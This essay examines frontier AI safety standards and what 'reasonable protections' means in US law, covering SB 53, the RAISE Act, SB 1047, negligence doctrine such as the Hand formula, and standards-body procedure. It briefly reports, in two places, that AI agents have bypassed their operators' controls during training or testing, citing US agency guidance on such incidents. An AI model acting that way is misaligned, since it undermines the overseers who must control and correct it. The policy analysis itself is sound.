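# Technical standards for frontier AI safety and the missing definition of reasonable protections

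## What a frontier AI safety standard is and whether one exists

A frontier AI safety standard would be a published document that tells the developer of a highly capable AI model how to keep that model from causing a catastrophe. It would say which dangers to test for, which protections to install, and how much remaining danger is too much. Several laws and bills already rely on such a document. California's SB 53, the subject of Singer and Phillips-Robins's *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), requires large developers to explain how they take account of recognised standards and industry best practice. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, required "reasonable" safety protocols and safeguards. No standards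 body has yet published an agreed definition of what phrases like these require of a developer.

The outline of a developer's duties is fairly settled, but the details are missing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, assess the risks, reduce them, and publish the framework. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, contrasts AI with nuclear facilities, which the government sorts into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. For AI, nobody has agreed when a model becomes dangerous or which safeguards each level of danger requires. *AI Governance at the Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined five US governance proposals and likewise found no consensus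 on techniques.

People disagree about whether this is a defect. ARI objects that a company could do almost nothing about catastrophic risks, say so publicly, and still comply with SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law a sensible trade-off because governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, and companies hold much of the technical expertise. The law therefore lets companies design their own practices but requires them to disclose the evidence. Someone must still decide how detailed a safety framework has to be, which Singer and colleagues count among the choices that will shape California's approach for years.

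### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. One example is Mythos, which Anthropic released to a restricted group in April 2026. According to CSIS, it can reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own across the major operating systems. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, so US bills usually go by the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and some add a test of cost or revenue. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Most laws put their heaviest duties on developers above a revenue or spending limit.

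*Critical harm* means mass casualties, or damage of about a billion dollars or more, that a model causes or enables. For example, a criminal group might use a model to write malware that takes down a national payment system and causes more than a billion dollars in losses. According to CSIS, current US bills set the casualty threshold at 50 to 100 deaths. The European Union's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, so a developer working in both the US and the EU has two different lists of harms to prevent.

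A *safety framework* is a developer's written account of how it tests for severe risks and guards against them. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Every framework in METR's original 2024 comparison relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger protection.

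An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported an evaluation of whether leading coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If the agents can, restricting access to the original tools is less effective.

A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers the chance of harm. On the same day, the institute reported on one safeguard, filtering the training data of openly available protein models. The filtering was effective and selective, but fine-tuning might undo it. Fine-tuning is further training, which anyone can do once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. A developer that filtered its data this way could truthfully report having a safeguard, but an outsider would still not know whether it was enough.

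### Who writes the rules, and what happens to a developer who ignores them

People in this field use the word "standard" loosely. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*, reported one company's proposals under a headline about AI standards. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the Australian government plans to legislate "AI Standards" backed by a regulator and penalties, which would be law. It helps to distinguish six kinds of rule.

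| Kind of rule | Who writes it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature | Fines, lawsuits or orders from a court or regulator |
| Regulator's guidance | A government agency | No penalty in itself, though a contract or a later rule may make it binding |
| Code of practice | Experts, companies and others, usually at a government's invitation | The developer has to show some other way of meeting the law behind the code |
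| Company policy | The developer | Whatever the developer decides, unless a law or a public promise ties its hands |
| Industry best practice | Companies, trade bodies and researchers | Damage to reputation, and possibly awkward evidence in a lawsuit |
| Consensus standard | A standards body, under published rules on participation and objections | Nothing, until a law or contract refers to it |

A code of practice is the closest to law. Independent experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose AI under the European Commission's direction. A developer that does not sign the code must still show the Commission that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

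Guidance has less formal force. Three US agencies recently issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), the centre for AI standards and testing within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), helped draft them. NIST cannot fine a company for ignoring the practices, but its documents can become binding when a buyer writes them into a contract. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* cites NIST's catalogue of security controls, which federal procurement rules require contractors to implement, and says a new NIST draft on AI data centres could end up in contracts too.

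Company policies are the easiest rules to change. ARI notes that a developer under SB 53 can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy. A public promise may be harder to abandon. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish developers for breaking the voluntary commitments they announced with the White House. The agency would then be enforcing whatever the company had promised, even if the promise was modest.

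A consensus standard is distinguished by how it is made. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe the usual American process, in which safety experts in an industry informally converge on good practices. A private standards body then turns some of those practices into a standard, with open participation, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. Legislators or agencies may later write the standard into law by reference, and international bodies try to reconcile it with other countries' standards. In the EU, a generally worded law often comes first and the standard follows. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the private route is slow and that industry employees fill many of the seats.

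One reply to their essay, by someone who had earlier written a report on AI standards, argued that standards are good at spreading practices from the leading firms to everyone else but bad at influencing the leaders. This difficulty matters more here because the leaders in frontier AI are the companies lawmakers want to reach, and they are still inventing the practices a committee would write down.

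### Process, performance and measurement

O'Keefe and colleagues quote the US government's definition of a standard, which covers procedures, levels of performance and test methods. For AI safety, it helps to distinguish these three types. A process standard requires the developer to carry out certain activities. A performance standard sets a result to reach. A measurement standard specifies how to run a test, so that two laboratories testing the same model get comparable results.

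An AI model might help someone with little training to build a biological weapon, and developers have already had to deal with models of roughly this kind. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), recent models crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons development. This triggered stronger protections under the developers' frameworks, in which the companies had set both the thresholds and the protections themselves.

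A process standard for this case might require the developer to test for biological weapons capability before release, consult outside biologists, record the results, name the executive who decides on release, and repeat these steps after every major update. A careless company could run a weak test, record the reassuring result, and still comply.

A performance standard would set the required outcome and let the developer choose any safeguards that achieve it. For example, it might limit how much the model helps untrained people complete a set of key laboratory steps: with all safeguards switched on, their success rate could be at most two percentage points higher than that of untrained people using a search engine. (The figure is invented for illustration; no standards body has published an agreed one.)

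The two-point limit is useless without a measurement standard, which would specify who takes part, how long they get, how hard the testers must try to draw out the model's abilities, and how many people to recruit. If about one person in ten succeeds in each group, a trial with 100 people per group has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points, four times the limit. Getting the margin down to two points takes about 1,700 people per group. A committee that wrote the performance standard without consulting the people who run the trials could easily produce a requirement that nobody can verify.

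With only a measurement standard, everyone would know how to obtain the number, but the developer could still release the model whatever the number was.

Existing material is spread unevenly across the three. The duties common to the laws and voluntary schemes in CSIS's comparison mostly concern process, namely assessing, mitigating and publishing. Work on measurement has started. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body supported by the large developers, collects emerging ways of testing for weapons-related abilities and presents them as a snapshot of a fast-moving practice. The same body's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the science of measuring AI safety as still relatively immature. Ten members of an international network of government institutes, including those of the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, completed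 their first joint guidance on evaluation in July 2026, as the AI Security Institute reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). There is still no agreed performance standard for catastrophic risk.

ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) says a government examiner should confirm both that a developer follows its framework and that the framework is adequate. The examiner can check compliance against the developer's own document, but judging adequacy requires criteria from outside the company, and a list of activities doesn't provide them.

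### Why the general AI management standards do not fill the gap

Two well-known documents already cover AI risk management in general, and a developer might reasonably ask why they are not enough.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, groups risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. An organisation assigns responsibility, works out where and how its system could do harm, assesses those harms, then ranks them and acts on them. *NIST AI RMF Targets Frontier Risk After Slowdown Call* (Chen, 2026) recommends the four functions as a structured way to catch risks before frontier models reach production. They probably help with that, but NIST states that the framework does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. The framework advises stopping development when catastrophic risks are present, but leaves the organisation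 to judge when that is. A 2024 companion document on generative AI lists help with chemical and biological weapons among the technology's risks and suggests actions, but it also sets no limit on acceptable risk.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a consensus standard from the two main international standards bodies. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. An outside certifier can audit a company against the standard. It requires the organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risk, but the organisation chooses what those criteria are.

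Suppose two developers face the biological weapons problem above. One refuses to release a model that raises an untrained person's chance of success by two percentage points, while the other refuses only if the increase reaches thirty. Both have a policy, a responsible executive, a documented assessment and an annual review. Both could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and accurately describe their work in the NIST framework's terms.

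The drafters had reason not to set a single limit on harm, because they wrote for hospitals, banks and recruiters as well as AI laboratories, and no one limit would make sense for all of them. A frontier standard can borrow their procedures for assigning responsibility and keeping records. It would have to add the dangers specific to frontier models, tests for those dangers, and a minimum level of protection that developers must meet.

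### The position in December 2026

No such standard exists as of early December 2026, though several groups say they are working towards one. In June ANSI (the American National Standards Institute), in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), invited participants to a formal US project on frontier risk, and in September Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported on the three developers' plan for a body of their own. The UK's institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), offers to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and disclaims any wish to impose requirements. Six governments and ten companies have signed a Paris declaration that commits them to common technical standards; BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI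 safety and security* names the United States, China, Google and Meta among those that have not. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law with mandatory safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Somebody would have to write those thresholds. Whoever does will face these decisions:

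1. What legal duty the standard serves, and what a court would take "reasonable" to mean.
2. Who writes it: a formal standards body open to outsiders, or a body that the developers run.
3. Which existing company practices it takes as its starting point.
4. How much risk is acceptable, and who has the authority to accept it.
5. Which tests show that a model is dangerous, and how far to trust them.
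6. Which safeguards each level of danger calls for, and what evidence shows that they are enough.
7. Who checks compliance, and what auditors and lawmakers should do until the text is ready.

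## What the law means by reasonable protections

Reasonable care is the ordinary test in American negligence law. Someone who causes harm is liable if they failed to take a precaution that a sensible person in their position would have taken. California's legislature wrote this test into a bill for frontier developers in 2024, and New York's legislature did much the same in 2025. California's governor vetoed that bill and New York rewrote its own, so neither text binds developers today. The laws that replaced them require a developer to publish its precautions and follow them. General negligence law still governs whether those precautions are good enough, and a judge or jury would have to decide that without an agreed standard.

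### How the duty of care dropped out of the statutes

The Californian bill was SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol good enough to meet its duty to "take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer had to test the model and "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards". The developer could not release the model "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

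Reasonable care depends on what the developer did, whereas unreasonable risk depends on how much danger remains afterwards. Under the unreasonable risk test, a developer that had taken every sensible precaution and still had a very dangerous model would have had to withhold it.

An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" of safety. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, opponents claimed that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no use of their model could lead to catastrophe, although the draft expressly said that full certainty was not required. The article says this misreading probably helped push legislators towards the more familiar "reasonable care".

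SB 1047 would have required developers to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from NIST and other reputable standard-setting organisations, but not to follow them. A court judging a developer's care would have weighed four factors, all "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

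The phrase "reasonable protections" comes from New York's RAISE Act. As the legislature passed it in June 2025, the act required a large developer to implement a "safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model. Under the act's definition of that term, the protocol had to describe "reasonable protections and procedures" that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" (*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place, and it could not deploy a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

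This New York ban applied only to unreasonable risks, so a court would still have had to decide what was reasonable. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists the ban under "strict liability", which overstates it, because under strict liability a developer is liable for harm no matter how careful it was or how reasonable the risk.

The deployment ban did not last. City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to California's SB 53. Industry lobbyists pressed her to remove the ban, and she agreed, according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025). She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 after legislators promised to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

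The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the whole original article with a new one that omits the duty to have reasonable protections, the safeguards duty and the ban. The word "reasonable" still has minor uses. For example, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident can run from a "reasonable belief" that one has happened. The nearest thing to a duty of care is a legislative finding that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A finding explains why legislators acted and may help a court interpret the rest, but nobody can be fined for breaching it.

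The original text may have been in force for about a week. It was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after the December signature. Eight days later, Hochul signed the amendment postponing the law to 1 January 2027. Nobody appears to have tried to enforce it during that time.

New York's current law is close to a copy of SB 53. Both laws require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten topics, including "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry consensus best practices". In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the developer must describe how it "approaches" these topics, while New York requires it to describe in detail how it "handles" them. In a later edition of the comparison, Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference and notes that neither law expressly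 requires any particular test.

Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. Another analysis, for the California Legislature, describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

| Text | What the developer owes | Role of outside standards | Largest civil penalty |
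|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer must consider them | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | A protocol of reasonable protections, appropriate safeguards, and no deployment at unreasonable risk | The yearly review must account for industry best practices | $10 million, then $30 million |
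| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published framework, which the developer must follow | The framework must describe how the developer incorporates them | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 | A published framework, which the developer must follow | The framework must describe how the developer incorporates them | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both surviving laws leave a developer's other legal duties intact. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalties in the table, and the RAISE Act expressly gives private citizens no right to sue under it. Victims of a catastrophe could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and a court would then have to decide what reasonable care required.

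### How a court decides without a standard

A negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused their injury. Each step would be hard in a frontier AI case. For instance, a developer whose model had helped a terrorist would argue that the terrorist's crime was the real cause. The standard matters most at the second step, where the jury or judge compares what the developer did with what a reasonable developer would have done.

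Jurors don't know how to secure an AI model, so each side calls experts. One side's expert might testify that any competent company would have monitored conversations for signs of weapons work, while the other side's might say that such monitoring was unproven at the time. Judges screen this evidence before the jury hears it. New York courts admit testimony based on a novel scientific method only if specialists in the field generally accept the method, and methods for estimating catastrophic AI risk may well not have that acceptance yet.

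The experts will spend much of their time on industry custom, meaning what other companies do. Custom is useful evidence because it shows that a precaution is feasible. It is also fairly easy to prove here, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and a lawyer can compare them. A developer that was the only one among its competitors to skip a safeguard would have to explain why.

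Matching competitors' precautions may not be enough, however. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs on the route heard radio forecasts of the storm and took shelter, but the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working receivers. The trial judge found that carrying a radio was almost universal practice. On appeal in 1932, Judge Learned Hand disagreed, noting that only one line of tugs supplied its boats with radios, but he still held the owners liable because a receiver was cheap and would have saved the barges. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what is required.

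The *T.J. Hooper* ruling was strictly about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but American courts treat it as the leading authority on custom in negligence. New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), in which a tenant was badly cut when the ordinary glass of his shower door broke. He had evidence that landlords commonly used safety glass. The court allowed a jury to consider that custom, but said the jury also had to find it reasonable. California judges likewise instruct juries that custom does not necessarily settle what a reasonable person would do. The main exception is medicine, where courts usually let the profession's own practice define proper care. Courts have mostly refused to treat software development as that kind of profession.

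If all the leading frontier AI developers had neglected a cheap and effective safeguard, a court could find every one of them negligent. A developer that did less than its rivals could still win by showing that its rivals' extra safeguard achieved little. Under SB 1047, too, comparison with other developers was relevant but not conclusive.

### The Hand formula

If custom doesn't settle which precautions a developer should have taken, the court needs another test. Judge Learned Hand supplied one in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the burden of keeping someone aboard (B), the probability that the barge would break away (P), and the size of the loss if it did (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L.

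Few safeguards bring the probability of harm down to zero. For most of them P has to be the *reduction* in probability that the safeguard achieves, usually written ΔP, and the test becomes:

B < ΔP × L

Suppose a hypothetical monitoring system costs $50 million a year and cuts the annual probability of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the system prevents an expected loss of $5 million a year. That is a tenth of its price, so a developer can reasonably do without it. If the catastrophe would cost $20 billion, the system prevents an expected loss of $100 million a year, and leaving it out is negligent. The expected savings equal the system's price when the catastrophe would cost $10 billion. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act put every loss above $1 billion in the same category, so the statutory definition of catastrophic risk doesn't help a developer make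 this calculation.

The result is very sensitive to the probability.

| Size of the loss | Reduction in annual probability | Expected loss prevented per year | Does reasonable care require the $50 million system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.5 percentage points | $5 million | No |
| $1 billion | 5 percentage points | $50 million | Exactly at the borderline |
| $20 billion | 0.5 percentage points | $100 million | Yes |
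| $20 billion | 0.05 percentage points | $10 million | No |

If the loss is $20 billion, an expert who overestimates the reduction tenfold would make a careful developer appear negligent. If the loss is $1 billion, a tenfold underestimate would make a borderline precaution appear unnecessary, and a larger underestimate would do the same for one the developer should have taken.

Errors of this size are hard to rule out because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and a run of safe years provides little evidence. If every developer faced the same constant risk, it would take about 600 developer-years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the annual probability was below half a percent. A dozen companies would need 50 years to accumulate that many, and their models would have changed greatly by then. Any figure an expert gives a jury will therefore rest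 on indirect tests and judgement.

The order in which a court considers precautions also matters. Suppose a simple filter costing $5 million achieves 0.4 points of the 0.5-percentage-point reduction in annual risk by itself. If the potential loss is $20 billion, the filter prevents an expected $80 million in losses a year, and reasonable care clearly requires it. The monitoring system then adds only the last 0.1 points, worth $20 million a year. If it still costs $50 million to run, reasonable care no longer requires it. A finding that one safeguard was unnecessary may therefore depend on the developer having another.

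The formula counts losses to everyone, but a company can't pay out more than it has. A developer with $5 billion in assets that considered only its own losses would value the half-point reduction at $25 million, even if the loss to society were $20 billion. It would therefore skip a $50 million precaution that the law requires. Liability after the event is a weak deterrent for harms that exceed a company's assets, which is a reason to decide on the precautions beforehand.

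Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Judges normally ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the formula mainly helps explain their verdicts. But lawyers on both sides would still argue about the quantities in it, which have no agreed values.

### What an agreed standard would change

A published standard would spare the court some of this work. How much depends on the legal force that lawmakers give it.

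Even without new legislation, a standard would be evidence of what reasonable care requires. If it called for the monitoring system, a developer without one would have to explain to the jury why not, and a developer with one could cite the standard in its defence. Neither would be certain to win, because under the reasoning in *T.J. Hooper* a court can find that a written standard, like an unwritten custom, requires too little.

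Legislators could go further and create a presumption of compliance, under which a developer that followed the standard would count as having met its legal duty unless someone proved otherwise. Harmonised standards work roughly this way in the European Union. California and New York already have a similar rule for one narrow duty, reporting safety incidents. State officials may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting rules at least as strict as the state's own. A developer can then meet the state's reporting duty by declaring that it will follow the designated document, but it violates state law if it fails to do so. Neither law extends this to the safeguards themselves, though legislators could easily copy the drafting once there was a suitable document to designate.

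A safe harbour protects the developer against liability. Ohio has had one for cybersecurity since 2018. A business that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's, has a defence against certain lawsuits over a data breach. A safe harbour would be the most valuable effect for frontier developers and the riskiest for victims. If the standard omitted the monitoring system, victims of the $20 billion catastrophe might recover nothing, even though the developer should have had the system under the Hand formula.

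Finally, a legislature or agency can incorporate a standard into law, which makes it compulsory. The US government did this on a large scale in the early 1970s, when it turned many private consensus standards into workplace safety rules. In many states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself, so the court doesn't need to weigh costs and probabilities. But a law usually incorporates one dated edition, which stays in force until somebody updates the reference. This is a bigger drawback for frontier models, which change far faster than workplace equipment such as ladders.

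The laws already passed also let developers bind themselves. If a developer's framework commits it to a named standard and the developer departs from it, the developer has failed "to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the attorney general can sue. But a Californian developer that promised the $50 million monitoring system and never built it would risk a penalty of only $1 million per violation. It could also withdraw the promise by publishing a revised framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

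### Whether the duty was too vague

Developers complained that the original RAISE Act didn't tell them what to do. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, wrote to legislators that the protocol would create busy work "without clear standards for satisfactory procedures and mitigations" (quoted in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*). The Alliance also said that developers cannot foresee every harm, and predicted that they would withhold advanced models from New York. Governor Hochul partly agreed, writing in her approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield (2025), *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*).

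The objection about foreseeing every harm is weak, because when a third party caused the harm, the bill held the developer responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the third party's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and reasonable measures could have prevented or mitigated the harm. The complaint about missing standards is much stronger. A penalty of up to $10 million and permission to deploy would both have depended on a judgement that could be reversed by a tenfold error in a number nobody can measure well. Gluck also thought that the bill described the protocol in so little detail that companies would be less sure how to comply than under SB 53.

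Supporters of an open-ended duty can reply that drivers, landlords and chemical companies already have to take reasonable care without a complete list of what it involves. Such a duty also adapts to new risks. A list of safeguards drawn up in 2024 might have left out protections against AI agents that get around their operators' controls during testing. By 2026 this problem was serious enough for three US agencies to issue guidance on it. A duty of reasonable care would cover the problem as soon as a sensible developer could foresee it.

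This reply is incomplete because negligence law becomes clearer as courts decide cases. Barge accidents were common enough to give courts many cases, but catastrophes are rare and too harmful to rely on for defining reasonable care. The original RAISE Act would have eased the problem by letting the attorney general sue before any harm occurred, though the first defendants would have paid the legal costs of finding out what the law meant.

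New York's amendments dealt with the vagueness by removing the duty. Hochul promised frameworks with "standardized criteria" in her message, but the law standardises only the list of topics they must cover. A developer with a weak test for biological weapons capability would probably still comply with both laws if it described the test in detail, ran it and reported the result honestly.

ARI adds that California has no systematic way to check even whether developers keep their promises. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI notes that Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough". Disclosure has some value for negligence law, because published frameworks show what each developer knew and what its rivals were doing. But a claimant can use that evidence only after somebody has been hurt.

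The industry was right that the duty lacked specifics, but that is a better reason to write the standard than to drop the duty. SB 1047 came closer to a workable arrangement because it combined a general duty with factors for the court to weigh and an instruction to consider outside guidance. Its weakness was that very little such guidance existed.

### Whether any court has applied the test

No court appears to have decided whether a frontier developer took reasonable care against a critical harm. SB 1047 never became law, the original RAISE Act was in force for at most a week, and the statutes that replaced them don't contain a reasonable care test. That leaves ordinary negligence suits, and those that have reached court so far concern harm to individual users. The best known is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought in Florida after her teenage son, a heavy user of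 the company's chatbots, killed himself. Google was also a defendant. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, finding only that they were legally arguable. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had considered whether the companies took reasonable care.

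## Writing the standard in a formal standards body

The established way to write such a standard is through a formal standards body. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) run international committees in which each country has one vote. In the United States, ANSI (the American National Standards Institute) accredits the organisations that write national standards and approves the standards they produce, but writes none itself. The experts who draft standards mostly come from companies, agencies, universities and advocacy groups, which pay for their participation. The standards body sets the rules on who may take part, how votes work and what happens to objections.

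### From proposal to publication

Suppose a university biosecurity group wants a standard requiring developers to monitor conversations for signs of weapons work. It first needs a committee to open a project. In ISO, two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve the proposal, and in a large committee at least five of them must promise to supply experts. In the US, the accredited organisation announces the project in ANSI's weekly bulletin, and anyone with a direct and material interest has 30 days to respond. ANSI's *Standards Action* (2026) for 10 April announced projects on wildlife forensics, women's health technology and electric motors, among others. Each notice explains the need for the standard and lists the stakeholders.

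A working group then writes the text, and much of the argument is about verbs. Under ISO and IEC's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. If the draft says a developer "shall" monitor conversations, an auditor can fail a company that doesn't. If a compromise changes the verb to "should", the company can skip the monitoring and still claim to conform.

The draft next goes out for comment, first within the committee and later to the public. In the April bulletin, readers had 30 or 45 days, depending on the document. ANSI requires comments to address particular sections, explain the objection in detail and, if appropriate, suggest other wording. A privacy group that opposed monitoring would therefore do best to propose a replacement clause.

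The committee votes on the draft, and ANSI's rules require it to consider each objection, try to resolve it, and tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. If an objection remains unresolved, the voters must see it and get a chance to change their votes. Anyone who thinks the committee broke its own procedures can appeal. In ISO, the main vote is the enquiry ballot, which lasts twelve weeks. A draft that passes can go straight to publication unless it needs technical changes, in which case it normally goes to a second ballot.

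Under both systems, a committee should review its standard about every five years. That is longer than the time between OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and December 2026.

### What counts as consensus

ISO/IEC Guide 2, the two bodies' shared vocabulary, defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but consensus doesn't require unanimity.

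The phrase "important part" is hard to interpret. One start-up that opposes monitoring probably isn't an important part of the concerned interests, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together almost certainly are, because the standard would exist mainly to govern companies like them. If all three kept opposing a clause, a chair would struggle to declare consensus, however many universities supported it.

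ANSI's Essential Requirements, which bind every organisation it accredits, describe consensus as substantial agreement among the affected interests, meaning more than a simple majority but not necessarily everyone. The document gives an example of a sufficient vote in which a majority of the committee takes part and at least two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, approve.

The same document sets rules on who sits on the committee. *Openness* means that anyone directly and materially affected may take part, without undue financial barriers. NIST's computing laboratory has its own procedures for writing American National Standards, and NIST (2025) promises to announce new committees widely enough to give affected parties a fair opportunity to take part. *Balance* means that the committee draws on different interest categories, such as producers, users and government. The usual test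 is that no category holds more than a third of the seats for a safety-related standard, or a majority for any other. The rule against *dominance* forbids any person, company or category from using superior leverage to deny other viewpoints a fair hearing.

Whether a frontier AI standard counts as safety-related can decide whether developers are able to block it. On a committee of 30 where everyone votes and approval takes two-thirds, the safety rule limits developers to 10 seats, so the other 20 members can pass a text that every developer opposes. The ordinary rule lets developers hold 15 seats, and any 11 of them can block a text. They could therefore prevent a strong standard, although they would need other members' votes to pass a weak one.

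### A 70% majority that fails

A draft standard passes ISO's enquiry ballot if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons.

The joint ISO and IEC committee for AI, JTC 1/SC 42, has 45 participating countries (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*). Suppose the monitoring standard reaches its enquiry ballot there, and 28 of these countries vote yes, 12 vote no and give technical reasons, and five abstain. No other country votes. The yes votes are 70% of the 40 votes cast, which satisfies the first condition, but the no votes are 30%, so the draft fails the second.

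| What happens | Yes | No | Share in favour | Share against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original ballot | 28 | 12 | 70% | 30% | Fails |
| Two opponents abstain instead | 28 | 10 | 73.7% | 26.3% | Fails |
| Three opponents abstain instead | 28 | 9 | 75.7% | 24.3% | Passes |
| Two opponents vote yes instead | 30 | 10 | 75% | 25% | Passes |

The committee's leaders would now look for two or three countries they could win over, and the easiest concession might be to change the "shall" to "should".

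Abstentions also make blocking easier. If all 45 countries vote, it takes 12 to stop a draft, but if 15 abstain, it takes only eight. Standards experts told Roberts and Ziosi that members from the Global South often abstain because they have too few people to follow the work. Some of the same experts said that large technology companies place staff on several countries' national committees at once. In that case, a company would need to persuade eight national committees to vote no, which is difficult but conceivable.

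### The American project on frontier risk

The most direct attempt at a formal frontier standard is INCITS 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", a US project that ANSI announced in June 2026. ANSI accredits INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards. According to ANSI, the document will cover every stage of managing the risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems, including the risk that they help with cyberattacks and biological threats. The laws in California and New York leave almost exactly this subject open.

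ANSI's announcement doesn't name who proposed the standard, but the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, is clearly close to the project. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the standard in the announcement and moderated a panel on it at ANSI's summit in Denver on 29 July. The summit agenda, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), describes the framework as drawing on leading developers' published risk management processes. An Oxford memo, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), had already compared those company documents with international risk management standards to find gaps and conflicts.

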